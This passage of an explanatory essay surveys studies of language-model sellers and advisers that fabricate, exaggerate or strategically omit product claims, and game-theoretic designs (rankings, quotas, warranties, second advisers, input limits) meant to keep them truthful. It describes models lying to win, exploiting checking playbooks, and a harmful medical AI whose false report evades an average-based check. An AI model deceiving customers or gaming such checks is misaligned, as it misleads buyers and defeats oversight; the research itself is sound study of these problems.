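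With 24 attributes, every model left out more. Grok's omission score rose from 0.08 to 0.50. One likely reason is that a single caught lie reduces the sender's score to zero, which makes lying riskier on a longer list. If a sender lies about one of six checkable attributes and the receiver checks two at random, the chance of being caught is 33%. With two lies among twelve attributes and four checks, the proportions are the same but the chance is 58%. Kimi, which had earned the most on the short list, kept fabricating at the same rate on the long one. Receivers caught it more often, and Grok overtook it.

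### What changed when the checks changed

Mahmud and colleagues isolated the effect of checking by rerunning one pairing, with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver, under two other sets of rules. When they removed the checks and the fees for making claims, fabrication and exaggeration both rose sharply. When the receiver automatically saw the true value of anything the sender stated, fabrication almost disappeared and the sender left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with automatic checking and least accurate with no checking.

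So under full checking, the sender switched from lying to staying silent, and unravelling did not follow. The comparison can't show whether partial checking would lead the sender to lie about comfort instead of mileage, because automatic checking covered every stated attribute. The version without checks also made claims free, so the missing checks may not explain all of the rise in lying.

### Why good senders were often poor receivers

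Mahmud and colleagues describe skill as a sender and as a receiver as "largely inverse", and see a trade-off between attack and defence. This pattern fits four of the five models. Across both list lengths, Grok and Kimi were the best two senders, while Gemini and GPT-5-mini were the best two receivers. GPT-4.1-mini came last in both roles, and the pattern almost disappears when it is included.

The table suggests a simpler explanation for the receivers' results, which is that they differed mainly in how much they spent on checks. All five were about equally accurate, with scores from 0.83 to 0.86, and accuracy minus the cost of checks gives each model's payoff to within 0.01. Kimi was a poor receiver because it spent too much on checks, and GPT-4.1-mini spent more on them than its estimates were worth. Gemini was a weak sender because it said little and its notes scored about 1 out of 5 for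 persuasiveness, while the other models' notes scored nearly 4. These results don't imply that a model good at deceiving must be bad at detecting deception.

The researchers then tried to improve Grok as a receiver without retraining it. For each game in the tournament, they identified the receiver that had scored highest against the same sender. They calculated how much these winners spent and how often they checked each attribute when the sender stated it. They put these figures into Grok's prompt as a playbook, along with a spending limit set 25% above the winners' average.

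On the long list, Grok's checking costs fell by 18.7% and its average payoff rose by 6.5%. Against its most difficult sender, its shortfall from the best receiver in each game shrank by 23.6%. On the short list, its payoff rose by only 0.8%. The test reused the senders' original messages, so the senders could not respond. A sender that knew the playbook could lie about the attributes that receivers using it rarely check.

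### Honesty instructions and complaints

A website with thousands of sellers may be unable to check any claim itself and may learn of false ones only through complaints. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a website using real product catalogues from 3,350 brands. A language model writes each listing after seeing some of the product's true attributes and its rivals' listings, and it can add further claims. An added claim counts as fabricated if the product's full catalogue record does not support it. A guess that happens to match the record therefore counts as true, and a real feature missing from the record counts as fabricated.

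The researchers first tried telling four models to be honest while also telling them to beat their competitors. They tested six wordings of the honesty instruction, including a polite request, a strict rule and a checklist. The models fabricated 43% to 93% of the claims they added, compared with 82% to 99% without an honesty instruction. The only wording that helped much was a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty. With it, Gemini 2.5 Flash fabricated 43% and GPT-4.1-mini 48%, but Llama 3.3 still fabricated 72% and Gemma 3 81%.

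These prompts contained conflicting orders. The competitive instruction said winning was the model's "ONLY objective". An alternative version, which produced rates of 52% to 83%, also told the model to "Ignore generic disclaimers", which a model could reasonably read as covering the honesty instruction. The results show that models often follow a direct order to win over a request for honesty. A seller whose operator gives no such order might behave better.

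Yang and colleagues then added a reputation penalty. When a seller's complaint rate exceeds 7.5%, the website lowers the seller's star rating, which reduces sales. The threshold allows for the roughly 5% of satisfied buyers who complain by mistake, and the penalty grows as the rate rises further above it. The penalty is 4.6 times as severe for a seller with a perfect rating as for one with a rating of zero, because they assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often when misled.

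Honest sellers kept all their sales with this allowance, but lost 11% of them under the same penalty without it. Buyers can also complain about claims that no inspector can verify. For example, a buyer can complain that a car is uncomfortable without having to prove it. However, buyers won't complain about a false claim they never notice.

The penalty alone hardly changed how often the models fabricated claims. Yang and colleagues tested this by comparing sellers with and without the penalty, giving both groups a neutral note about reviewing their work at the same points. Fabrication fell only when the penalised sellers instead received a note that blamed a drop in their rating and sales on a change to their listing and told them not to bring that change back. Compared with the unpenalised sellers, this cut fabrication by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two open models and by 17 and 34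 points for the two closed ones. The 95% confidence intervals, from 30 simulated markets, were 3 to 4 points either way.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the note never mentions honesty and sellers who could lie at no cost kept lying. But those sellers never received the note. When the researchers showed a note in every round, sellers became honest even where lying cost nothing, which suggests that much of the effect comes from being told to undo something. A website could send such notes, but a dealer who profits from false listings could filter them out before the AI reads them.

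The allowance for mistaken complaints also lets a seller tell some lies without penalty. The researchers calculated that a seller that kept its complaints exactly at the limit could mislead about 2% of buyers, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints were four times as common. When they told models to exploit the allowance, the models misjudged it, lied too much and lost their ratings.

### Reputation with and without warranties

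A warranty commits a seller to pay if a claim is false. It costs little to honour if the claim is true, so buyers should treat a missing warranty much like a missing record. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, test this with GPT-4o playing ten buyers and ten sellers who trade for ten rounds. Each product is of high or low quality, and buyers learn which only after paying.

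A high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, so an honest seller earns $4. A low-quality one costs $2, so a seller who passes it off as high quality earns $6. In one version of the market, buyers can respond to a false claim only with a bad rating. In the other, sellers may also attach a warranty backed by an $8 deposit. A buyer who challenges a false claim pays $1 and receives the deposit, so the seller loses $2 overall. On warranted products, honesty pays better than lying if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

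Over five runs of each version, the averages and standard deviations were:

| | Reputation only | Reputation and warranties |
|---|---|---|
| Total sales | 357.0 ± 33.5 | 461.6 ± 30.9 |
| Deceptive sales | 45.8 ± 21.5 | 14.0 ± 9.4 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 ± 47 | $1,625 ± 38 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 ± 259 | $1,485 ± 72 |

Deceptive sales fell from about 13% of the total to 3%. With so few runs, the standard error of the drop is about 10 sales, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. In another table, Lei and colleagues give 131.6 deceptive listings per run for a reputation-only market, about 26% of the total, and don't explain the difference.

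The payoffs don't explain these results well. Every listed product sold, whatever the seller's rating, so lying was always the most profitable strategy in the reputation-only market. A seller could earn $54 a round by listing nine low-quality products as high-quality, compared with $16 from four honest high-quality ones. Given those payoffs, GPT-4o lied surprisingly little. In the market with warranties, products without them sold just as reliably, so a seller maximizing profit would have left the warranty off its false listings. If buyers had refused to buy products advertised as high-quality without a warranty, as Lei and colleagues' theory predicts, sellers would have had a financial reason to be honest.

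The researchers also posted messages to the sellers about financial pressure. When the message was about higher platform fees, deceptive sales averaged 7.4 per run with reputation alone and none with warranties. For an urgent debt, the averages were 9.6 and 1.0. For a price war, they were 9.8 and 8.0, which is no clear difference. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war weakens warranties by squeezing profit margins, but prices in the simulation were fixed, so the margins never changed and the sellers were responding to the wording of the message.

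Products in this market also have only one hidden attribute, so the experiment can't show whether a warranty on mileage would lead sellers to shift their lies from mileage to comfort.

### From simulated sellers to real ones

The effect of a rule in these simulations can depend on a single line in the prompt. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both experts and customers in a market like car repair, where the expert knows whether a customer needs a cheap or an expensive fix. Over 16 rounds, experts with no stated goal planned to cheat most of the time. Letting customers recognise individual experts raised the market's total income from $234 to $322. When experts were prompted to care only about their own payoff, the same change lowered total income from about $15 a round to $9.75. Experts prompted to care about fairness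 or total welfare rarely shortchanged customers.

Making the work verifiable, so that experts could charge only for the treatment they had provided, did not reliably help either. In theory, customers should then compare an expert's profit on each treatment to work out which one the expert will push. The GPT-5.1 customers looked mainly at whether prices were low. In the one-round version, making experts liable for solving the problem brought every customer into the market, although many experts still overcharged. Erlei and Meub found that verifiability and reputation affected the models less consistently than they had affected people in an earlier experiment, and sometimes in the opposite direction.

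Simulated buyers are a particular weakness, because unravelling depends on buyers who are suspicious of silence and of claims that nobody backs. In Yang and colleagues' study, model buyers chose a listing padded with false features over an honest one at least 80% of the time. They were instructed to choose by the listed attributes and price, and nothing in the prompt gave them reason to doubt either. Human buyers might be more suspicious, or they might not read the listing.

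These simulations also leave out much of what restrains or tempts a real seller. Their sellers have no brand to protect beyond a star rating, cannot be sued and have no operator reviewing the listings. The researchers decided how often misled buyers complain, or let buyers know a product's full quality after purchase, whereas a real buyer may take years to discover that a car was in a flood. Most importantly, the sellers were general-purpose models following prompts for a few rounds. A company that trained a model on sales data would reward it for whatever listings sold. After thousands of such rewards, even a model that ignored a falling star rating in these simulations might learn exactly which claims draw complaints.

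## Comparing attributes, setting quotas and asking a second adviser

An AI that would exaggerate every claim nobody can check may still say truthfully which of two such claims is stronger. Calling one attribute better means calling the other worse, so the AI's gain on the first is offset by a loss on the second. Such comparisons can be informative even when the AI's report on any single attribute would be worthless.

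### Which one is better?

Suppose a car has two attributes that no inspector can verify, comfort and handling. Each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the two are independent. The AI's objective is to maximize the sum of the buyer's two estimates. If it is allowed to report any values, it will claim 1 for both, and a buyer who expects this will keep her initial estimate of 1/2 for each.

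Suppose the AI says only which attribute is better. The higher of two such values averages 2/3 and the lower 1/3, so these become the buyer's estimates. They add up to 1 whichever attribute the AI names, so it gains nothing by naming the wrong one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2007), in *Comparative cheap talk*, prove that rankings are credible for any number of attributes if two conditions hold. First, the attributes must have the same odds of taking each value and must matter equally to each side. Second, a higher estimate of an attribute must be worth at least as much to the AI when the attribute is better as when it is worse, and a matching condition must hold for the buyer.

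In the Crawford–Sobel example, the AI wants each estimate to exceed the truth by b, and it meets these conditions at any b. With a single attribute, it could say nothing credible at a bias of 0.25. If b is 1, comfort is 0.8 and handling is 0.4, the AI loses 2.42 by naming comfort as the higher attribute and 2.69 by naming handling, so it strictly prefers the truth.

Ranking two attributes removes a third of the buyer's average squared error. Ranking n independent attributes of this kind leaves 2/(n + 1) of the error, so ranking four removes 60%, slightly more than the words "low" and "high" removed when the bias was 0.12, and ranking 99 removes 98%. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove more generally that a buyer learns practically everything from a complete ranking of many independent attributes.

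A buyer learns less from a ranking when the cars' conditions are not independent. If a dealer stored all its cars badly, even a long ranking shows only how each car compares with the others, not that they are all in poor condition.

An AI may also prefer to give less than the full ranking. Suppose a dealer has three cars and buyers visit only those they rate at 0.6 or more. Given the full ranking, buyers rate the cars at 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so they visit only the first. If the AI says only "these two are the best", buyers rate both at 5/8 and visit both. With a very large stock, the full ranking brings visitors to 40% of the cars and the vaguer one to 80%. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest that this may be why some elite universities inflate grades. Buyers always do at least as well with the full ranking, so a website that wants to protect them should require it.

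### When one attribute matters more

Suppose the AI cares twice as much about comfort as about handling. Naming comfort now earns it 2 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 5/3, and naming handling earns 2 × 1/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. It will always name comfort, so the buyer learns nothing from the report.

The buyer can restore credibility by asking instead whether a car's comfort is more than twice its handling. The true answer is "yes" for a quarter of cars, which average 2/3 for comfort and 1/6 for handling. The rest average 4/9 and 11/18. "Yes" then earns the AI 2 × 2/3 + 1/6 = 3/2, and "no" earns it 2 × 4/9 + 11/18 = 3/2, so it has no reason to lie. The buyer can also keep the original wording, letting the AI say "comfort is better" and taking it to mean "more than twice as good".

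Other dividing lines work too. One passes through the middle of the square of possible cars. If comfort counts w times as much as handling, its slope is

√(3 + w²) − w,

which is 1 when the two count equally and about 0.65 when w is 2. The more the AI cares about comfort, the flatter this line becomes, until the message says little more than whether the handling is above one half. The buyer therefore learns most about the attribute that matters less to the AI. The question about "twice" shows the same lopsidedness, removing 44% of her squared error about handling and only 11% about comfort.

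Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, show that such a line exists whatever the weights and however the attributes are distributed. If a line through any point inside the square turns through half a circle, the two messages swap meanings, so an AI that preferred the first message at the start prefers the second at the end. At some angle in between, the AI must be indifferent between them, and there it will answer truthfully. The argument requires that the AI's payoff depend only on the buyer's estimates, and that the buyer know what the payoff is.

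She can't learn how good the car is on the AI's own scale, which is twice the comfort plus the handling. Her estimate of that total stays at 3/2 whatever the answer. A car with a comfort of 0.9 and handling of 0.3 gets the same "yes" as one with 0.3 and 0.1. More questions can narrow her estimates of comfort and handling, but each has to leave her estimate of the total unchanged. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that when the AI's payoff is a weighted sum of n estimates, the AI can reveal almost everything in n − 1 dimensions. The remaining dimension is the weighted sum, which the AI wants to inflate.

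Even this limited information can help both sides. Suppose a buyer will choose one of two cars or walk away, and the value to her of walking away is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the AI reports nothing, she values each car at 1/2 and buys half the time. If it names the better one, she values that car at 2/3 and buys two thirds of the time.

The option of walking away can also make a comparison unreliable when the buyer already knows different things about the two cars. Suppose she knows that car B is worth 0.5, car A is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 1, and walking away is worth 0.6. If the AI always named the better car, she would value A at 0.75 on hearing "A" and buy it, but she would leave on hearing "B". An AI that wants to sell something will therefore name A even when B is better, and a buyer who expects that will value A at 0.5 and leave as well. Che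 et al. find in *Pandering to Persuade* that some such distortion is unavoidable once the two sides disagree enough about whether she should walk away, even if they agree on which car is better.

### How much the buyer must know about the AI's aims

The right question depends on the AI's weights. A buyer might guess the weights of a human salesperson on commission, but an AI that learned to sell from sales data may have weights that even its operator has never measured. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a buyer can tolerate some uncertainty about them. If the AI might favour either of two manufacturers and the buyer cannot tell which, the AI can still say something credible as long as it knows about at least three products. Comparisons also remain credible when there is a small chance that the AI has quite different aims, because an AI with those aims would make the same recommendation every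 time.

The result is also less robust when the AI's preferred estimate depends on the truth, as in the Crawford–Sobel model. In the 2007 paper, if the AI wants both estimates to be 0.5 too high, comparisons work as long as neither attribute counts more than three times as much as the other. At a bias of 1, the limit falls to five thirds. According to Chakraborty and Harbaugh, Gilat Levy and Ronny Razin showed in 2007 that a large enough bias rules out any informative message when the attributes are correlated and sufficiently unlike each other.

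Correlation between attributes can give the AI a reason to lie. Suppose the AI cares almost entirely about a car's comfort, so it would normally have little reason to lie about handling. If cars with good handling also tend to be comfortable, praising the handling raises the buyer's estimate of the comfort, so the AI has a reason to praise the handling every time, even when it is poor.

This is compatible with the claim that a credible question always exists, because the two results concern different AIs. Chakraborty and Harbaugh assume that the truth has no effect on which estimates the AI prefers. An AI with a very large bias nearly fits this assumption, since it wants much higher estimates whatever the truth is. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that as the biases grow in fixed proportion, the AI's gain from departing from the truthful answer shrinks towards zero. So the breakdown Levy and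 Razin describe probably matters most for an AI that pursues even the smallest advantage. A small separate reason to be truthful might be enough to prevent the breakdown.

An extreme bias about one attribute can even help the buyer learn about another. Suppose the AI wants the comfort estimate to be 1 too high and the handling estimate to be 0.25 too high, which is just enough to make any statement about handling alone worthless. If the buyer asks about both together, the AI can credibly send one of two messages. One leads her to estimate comfort at 0.54 and handling at 0.11, and the other leads her to estimate them at 0.49 and 0.61. The AI wants a higher comfort estimate so strongly that it will admit to very poor handling to raise the comfort estimate by 0.05.

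Adding attributes also helps because, with enough of them, some are bound to matter about equally. At a bias of 1, the AI can credibly compare two attributes if the less important one counts at least roughly 60% as much as the other. A list of six independent attributes must contain such a pair if the least important counts a tenth as much as the most important. Without such a pair, each attribute would count less than 60% as much as the next most important one, and the least important would count less than 8% as much as the most important.

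### Quotas

A comparison works by making the AI give up one claim to make another. A quota does the same across many separate reports. Suppose half of all used cars are comfortable and a dealer lists 100 used cars. The website lets the AI label exactly 50 as "comfortable" and puts those on its front page. The AI can't call every car comfortable, so it can only choose which cars get the label. If a front-page spot earns more for a comfortable car than for an uncomfortable one, the AI will give the labels to the comfortable cars.

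In *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005) prove a general version for any number of parties. Each party reports its preferences on many separate decisions, and the reports must match the frequencies everyone expects. The designer then makes each decision as if the reports were true.

In one of their examples, two people vote on a series of proposals. Each favours or opposes each proposal, strongly (worth 2) or weakly (worth 1), with all four cases equally likely. The designer wants the stronger preference to win. In a single vote, both people would claim to feel strongly. Over many votes, the designer can let each person claim strong support only a quarter of the time. Claiming strong rather than weak support raises a voter's chance of winning from 62.5% to 87.5%. That increase is worth 0.5 on a proposal the voter strongly favours and 0.25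 on one they weakly favour, so voters save the claim for the proposals that matter most to them. No payments are needed, and a voter who is as truthful as the quota allows gets close to the intended benefit whatever the other voter does.

A quota works only if the parties would not want to trade one decision for another. If the website put the *uncomfortable* cars on the front page, the AI would gain by swapping the labels, and a quota would not stop it. Jackson and Sonnenschein rule this out by requiring the decision rule to be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make one party better off on average without making another worse off.

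Quotas need many cases because the actual numbers vary by chance. If the quota is 50 comfortable cars out of 100, the true number will usually differ from 50, and the AI has to mislabel enough cars to make up the difference, about 4% on average. The average is 19% with four cars and a quota of two, and 0.4% with 10,000 cars and a quota of 5,000. *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) "Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions"* (Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel, 2022) corrects a bound in the original definition of near-truthfulness but confirms that the share of lies approaches zero as the number of cases grows.

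More cases don't help if the quota is wrong. If only 30% of the cars are comfortable and the website requires 50%, the AI has to put false labels on about 20 cars in every 100, however many it lists. A dealer whose cars are better than average must describe some good cars as bad. The cases also have to be independent. If a flood damaged the whole lot, the AI would still label half the cars "comfortable", and buyers would see nothing unusual, because neither a quota nor a ranking reveals a fault that all the cars share.

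A designer might want to apply the same idea to a chatbot's answers. If past audits found that 20% of the chatbot's claims were false, the designer could require it to mark 20% of its claims as doubtful. That would prevent it from expressing confidence in everything. But its error rate may be very different on tax law than on capital cities, so the quota would force it to mark sound claims as doubtful in one answer and express confidence in weak ones in another.

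### Ranking items that someone else has graded

An owner of several items often knows more about them than the people who grade them. For example, a company selling leased cars knows which ones gave trouble, while a valuation agency sees each car only briefly. In *A Truthful Owner-Assisted Scoring Mechanism*, Su (2022) proposes the Isotonic Mechanism, which combines the owner's knowledge with the grades. The owner ranks the items before seeing the grades. The graders then take the ranking as true and change the grades as little as possible, measured by squared distance, to make them fit it.

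Suppose two cars deserve grades of 8 and 6, and the agency's grade for each is equally likely to be two points too high or two too low. When the grades contradict the company's ranking, the closest pair that fits gives both cars the average:

| Agency's grades | After an honest ranking | After a reversed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 8 | 10 and 8 | 9 and 9 |
| 10 and 4 | 10 and 4 | 7 and 7 |
| 6 and 8 | 7 and 7 | 6 and 8 |
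| 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 | 5 and 5 |

No ranking changes the total in any row, but a false ranking makes the two grades equal in three cases out of four instead of one. Su assumes that the owner's payoff is convex, meaning that each extra point is worth at least as much as the one before. Such an owner never prefers two equal grades to unequal ones with the same total. If the payoff from each car is the square of its grade, the company earns 107.5 on average by ranking honestly and 102.5 by reversing the order. The honest ranking also makes the grades more accurate, reducing their total squared error from 8 to 6.5 on average. Su finds that the improvement is largest when there are many items and the grades are very noisy.

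Convexity seems reasonable for prizes. Su gives the example of research papers, where a best-paper award brings far more attention than a slightly better score. Convexity fails when an item only has to reach a passing grade. If the website lists any car with a grade of at least 5, the company gets both cars listed every time by reversing the order, but an average of 1.5 cars listed by being honest. Su also considers two ways of relaxing the convexity assumption.

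Could the appraiser ask for more than a ranking? Su proves that the answer is no, if the question has to keep every owner with a convex payoff honest. To see why, consider some questions that ask for more:

- "Does the first car deserve more than 7?" A "yes" makes the appraiser raise any lower grade to 7, so the company always says yes.
- "Does the first car deserve more than twice the grade of the second?" If the agency's grades are 9 and 3, a "no" changes them to 8.4 and 4.2, which raises the total from 12 to 12.6. If they are 8 and 6, a "yes" changes them to 8.8 and 4.4, which lowers it from 14 to 13.2. A company that cares only about the total always says no.
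- "Is the first car at least two points better?" This leaves the total alone. But a "yes" can spread grades of 5 and 5 out to 6 and 4, while a "no" can squeeze 8 and 4 into 7 and 5. If the true gap is just under two points and the agency is fairly accurate, a company with a strictly convex payoff says yes.

The only safe boundary between two answers is where two items are equal. A truthful question must therefore be made up of comparisons between pairs of items, and a complete ranking contains every such comparison. There are n! possible rankings of n items, so no truthful question can have more than n! possible answers. If the designer knows the owner's exact payoff, other questions may work, as "more than twice the handling" did for an AI with known weights.

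Asking the owner to name the single best item is safe, but some other questions made of comparisons are not. The mechanism also needs at least two items and grades on a common scale, so it suits a researcher with many submissions to one conference (Su mentions one who had 32). It suits a single car less well, because its mileage and comfort can't be ranked against each other until someone decides how many miles a point of comfort is worth.

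### A second adviser

With one adviser, something always stays hidden, but a second adviser with a different bias can sometimes reveal it. Battaglini (2002) proves in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that two advisers who know the facts can reveal everything about several attributes, even if both are extremely biased.

A draft of the same paper, Battaglini (1999), starts with the US House of Representatives' 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act. Environmentalists supplied evidence about health, and the car industry supplied evidence about jobs. Each side had strong views and mostly ignored the other's subject, but the House still learned a good deal about both subjects.

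Suppose the dealer's AI wants the buyer to overestimate both comfort and handling by 0.3. A second AI works for the firm that fitted the suspension. It wants her to overestimate handling by 0.3 but to estimate comfort correctly. The car's true comfort is 0.4 and its handling is 0.6. The buyer asks the dealer's AI for the handling and, separately, asks the suspension firm's AI for the sum of the two attributes. She then subtracts the handling from the sum to get the comfort.

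The buyer can get a truthful answer about handling from the dealer's AI, even though that AI has an incentive to inflate it, because the suspension firm's AI reports the sum of handling and comfort. Every point the dealer's AI adds to the handling estimate therefore comes off the comfort estimate. If it reports 0.7 instead of 0.6, the buyer estimates 0.7 for handling and 0.3 for comfort, and the AI's loss (the squared distance between the buyer's estimates and the ones the AI aims for) rises from 0.18 to 0.20. The suspension firm's AI can change only the comfort estimate, because the dealer's AI has already set the handling estimate. It aims for an accurate comfort estimate, so it reports the true sum.

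The general method is to choose the questions so that each adviser can move the buyer's estimates only at right angles to its own bias. A small move in that direction brings the estimates no closer to what the adviser wants. With two attributes, the buyer can always find such questions unless the two biases lie along the same line. The method works whatever the size of the biases, but the buyer has to know their directions. Two copies of the same AI model would presumably share a bias, so asking both would add nothing.

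A second adviser is much less useful when there is only one attribute, because two biases can then only point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Battaglini shows that full revelation is sometimes possible even then, but only if the buyer reacts to disagreement in implausible ways. Full revelation with one attribute also fails if each adviser has even a tiny chance of being mistaken, whereas the method for two attributes still works.

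Asking a second adviser can still magnify errors. Suppose the suspension firm's AI were also biased towards inflating the comfort, by 90% as much as the handling. The buyer would then have to ask the dealer's AI for the handling plus 0.9 times the comfort, and multiply the difference between the two answers by ten to find the comfort. An error of 0.02 in either answer would make her estimate wrong by 0.2.

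A more basic limit is that Battaglini assumes the attributes can take any value, whereas real attributes usually have a best and a worst value. Suppose the dealer's AI wants both estimates as high as possible, and the second adviser is a rival dealer's AI that wants both as low as possible but cares more about the handling. Their biases do not lie along the same line, so the method would work on an unlimited scale. But suppose both attributes run from 0 to 1, and the dealer's AI reports a perfect car, with 1 for both, while the rival's AI reports a worthless one, with 0 for both. If the buyer settles on anything above 0, the dealer's AI will make the same claim about a worthless car, and if she settles on anything below 1, the rival's AI will call a perfect car worthless. No estimate deters both lies, so these two advisers can't always reveal the truth.

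When both advisers want higher estimates, the buyer can avoid this problem by threatening to treat the car as worthless if their reports conflict. But then an honest mistake by one adviser would badly hurt both, and a real buyer seems to have little reason to carry out the threat.

### Competing AI systems

Battaglini's buyer has to know each adviser's bias and work out what to ask. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study whether competition between AI providers could make this unnecessary. Their main assumption is that the user's interests are approximately a weighted average of the providers' interests, plus a constant, so that her utility lies close to the *convex hull* of theirs. No single provider has to share her aims, and she doesn't have to know the weights.

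Suppose three dealers each offer an AI that helps people choose a car, and every car comes from one of the three. Each AI values the buyer's benefit but gets a bonus of 3 if she picks its own dealer's car. All three are biased, but whichever car she picks, exactly one of them gets the bonus, so their average payoff is always her benefit plus 1, which differs from her interests only by a constant. Collina and colleagues give a similar example with medical AIs that drug companies sponsor.

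Now suppose the buyer tests all three AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best. Her ideal car comes from the second dealer and is worth 8 to her, but she currently buys the first dealer's car, which is worth 6. The three AIs get 9, 6 and 6, but would get 8, 11 and 8 if she bought her ideal car. The second dealer therefore gains by offering an AI that gives honest advice, because she will choose it. In any such market, advice that makes the buyer better off must also raise the providers' average payoff, so at least one provider would gain by offering it. The market can settle only when she is already getting roughly the best advice available.

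Collina and colleagues prove this for a buyer who picks one AI, without further assumptions about what each side knows. They also prove that, in every equilibrium of the competition, a buyer who consults every AI before deciding learns which action is best if a perfectly aligned AI could have taught her this. In their third result, the buyer reports her current beliefs truthfully during each conversation and then chooses somewhat imprecisely. She also does nearly as well as with an aligned AI, provided that such an AI could have taught her the approximate value of every option.

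The average stops matching her interests as soon as the providers share a bias. Suppose that the buyer could also keep her old car, and that each AI got its bonus of 3 whenever she bought a new one, whichever dealer sold it. If the old car is worth 7 to her and the best new one 6, each AI gets 9 if she buys the new one and 7 if she doesn't. All three would therefore do best by recommending the best new car, even though she would be better off keeping the old one. In the original example, the average would also stop matching her interests if one dealer offered no AI, because no AI would get a bonus when she bought that dealer's car. The other two AIs might still recommend it, since her benefit counts towards their payoffs, but the guarantee would be weaker. Collina and colleagues suggest that biases might also cancel out if random errors in training caused each AI's aims to differ from the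 user's. The errors would have to be largely unrelated, though, and companies that train on similar data, or reward their models for pleasing users, may well make the same ones.

The experiments mainly test whether the assumption is plausible. In one, a language model with a handwritten prompt stood in for the user and judged 1,000 ethical scenarios. The researchers had another model reword the prompt in 100 ways to create 100 imperfect AIs. They compared the user's judgements with those of the best single AI and with the best weighted average of all 100. They repeated the test with people's film ratings and with opinion polls that both people and language models had answered. In every case, the best weighted average matched the user substantially better than any single AI did.

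The best weighted average can never do worse than the best single AI, because all the weight can go on that AI, so only the size of the improvement is informative. Rewording one prompt also favours the assumption, because the resulting AIs differ from the user in scattered ways, with no shared commercial motive. The polling data are better evidence, because those answers came from real people and from models that nobody had built around them.

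The researchers also simulated a simplified version of the competition in which the user picks one AI. This user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and sometimes much better. The simulated providers knew exactly what they wanted and kept adjusting until none could gain by adjusting further. Real companies learn slowly which advice wins customers, and a buyer who tests several AIs before choosing one may not notice for years that its advice was poor.

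## Limiting what the AI knows

The methods so far change what the AI gains from a lie. A designer can also withhold the knowledge that makes a lie possible or worthwhile. An AI can't profit from misdescribing a car unless it knows something about the car, what the buyer wants and which claims an inspector will check. If it learns from experience, it also needs to know which of its earlier listings sold. The designer can try to withhold any of these four things. However, each restriction also limits an AI that would have told the truth, and the AI can sometimes work out what it wasn't told.

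### A false report that matches the averages

Withholding the accident record from an AI prevents it from deliberately hiding the collision, but also from reporting it. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies this trade-off for a hospital that does not know whether its AI's goal is to help or harm.

Suppose a treatment would succeed for 40% of patients. The hospital gains 1 for each success, loses 1 for each failure and gets 0 for each patient it leaves untreated. It lets the AI see one yes-or-no attribute, such as a pattern in a heart recording, which 40% of patients have. The hospital doesn't know how this attribute relates to success. The AI reports one success rate for patients with the attribute and another for patients without it, and the hospital treats any group with a reported rate of at least 50%.

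The hospital can test this report only against the known average. Suppose the patients with the attribute are exactly those the treatment would help. A helpful AI reports rates of 100% and 0%, the hospital treats the 40% who benefit, and its average payoff per patient is +0.4. A harmful AI reports 0% for patients with the attribute and two thirds for the rest. The hospital then treats the other 60%, none of whom benefit, and its average payoff is −0.6. It cannot detect the lie, because two thirds of 60% is 40%, which matches the known average.

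The harmful AI overstates one group and understates the other to compensate. The known average limits its total claims much as a quota would, but neither stops an AI that gains by swapping the labels.

The hospital can protect itself by choosing a rarer attribute. Suppose only 19% of patients have it. To get the other 81% treated, the AI would have to report a success rate of at least 50% for them, which would put the overall average above 40%. The AI can therefore get only the 19% treated, so the payoff is between −0.19 and +0.19. This protection fails at 20%, because a 50% success rate among the other 80% is consistent with an overall average of 40%, so the harmful AI can get them treated. In the worst case, the hospital helps 20% of patients and fails with 60%, for a payoff of −0.4.

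### Why the best limits are asymmetric

In *Friend or Foe*, the revised version of June 2026, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) no longer ask the AI for a report but let it choose the patients, while the hospital fixes the share of each group to treat. In terms of best and worst cases, this is never worse for the hospital than asking for a report, because a harmful AI can no longer influence how many patients the hospital treats. If the hospital treats 40% and the AI's inputs are unrestricted, a helpful AI picks the 40% who benefit, for a payoff of +0.4. A harmful AI picks 40% who don't benefit, for a payoff of −0.4 instead of −0.6.

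Treating fewer patients reduces the risk and the benefit equally. If the hospital treats 20% of them, the payoffs are +0.2 in the best case and −0.2 in the worst. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unrestricted inputs, every unit of gain in the best case requires a unit of loss in the worst. A hospital that gives more weight to the worst case than to the best should then ignore the AI.

The hospital can get better terms by limiting how much the inputs reveal. Suppose it chooses inputs so that no patient's chance of success can appear to be below 25%. A scan would do this if it detected half of the patients who would benefit and never gave a false alarm. It would be positive for 20% of patients, all of whom would benefit. A quarter of the other 80% would also benefit.

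The hospital now treats 20% of patients. A helpful AI picks those with positive scans, for a payoff of +0.2. A harmful AI picks from the rest, but the treatment still succeeds for a quarter of those patients. It therefore succeeds for 5% of all patients and fails for 15%, for a payoff of −0.1.

Other limits give worse terms. In each row below, the hospital treats the share of patients that gets the most out of a helpful AI:

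| Range in which a patient's chance of success can appear | Share treated | Payoff with a helpful AI | Payoff with a harmful AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 40% | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 20% to 80% | 33% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 25% to 100% | 20% | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0% to 75% | 53% | +0.27 | −0.43 |

A symmetric range of 20% to 80% has the same benefit as the 25% floor and twice the risk. A ceiling without a floor does worst, because even the most promising patients have only a 75% chance. The hospital so has to treat more people to gain anything, which gives a harmful AI more people to mistreat.

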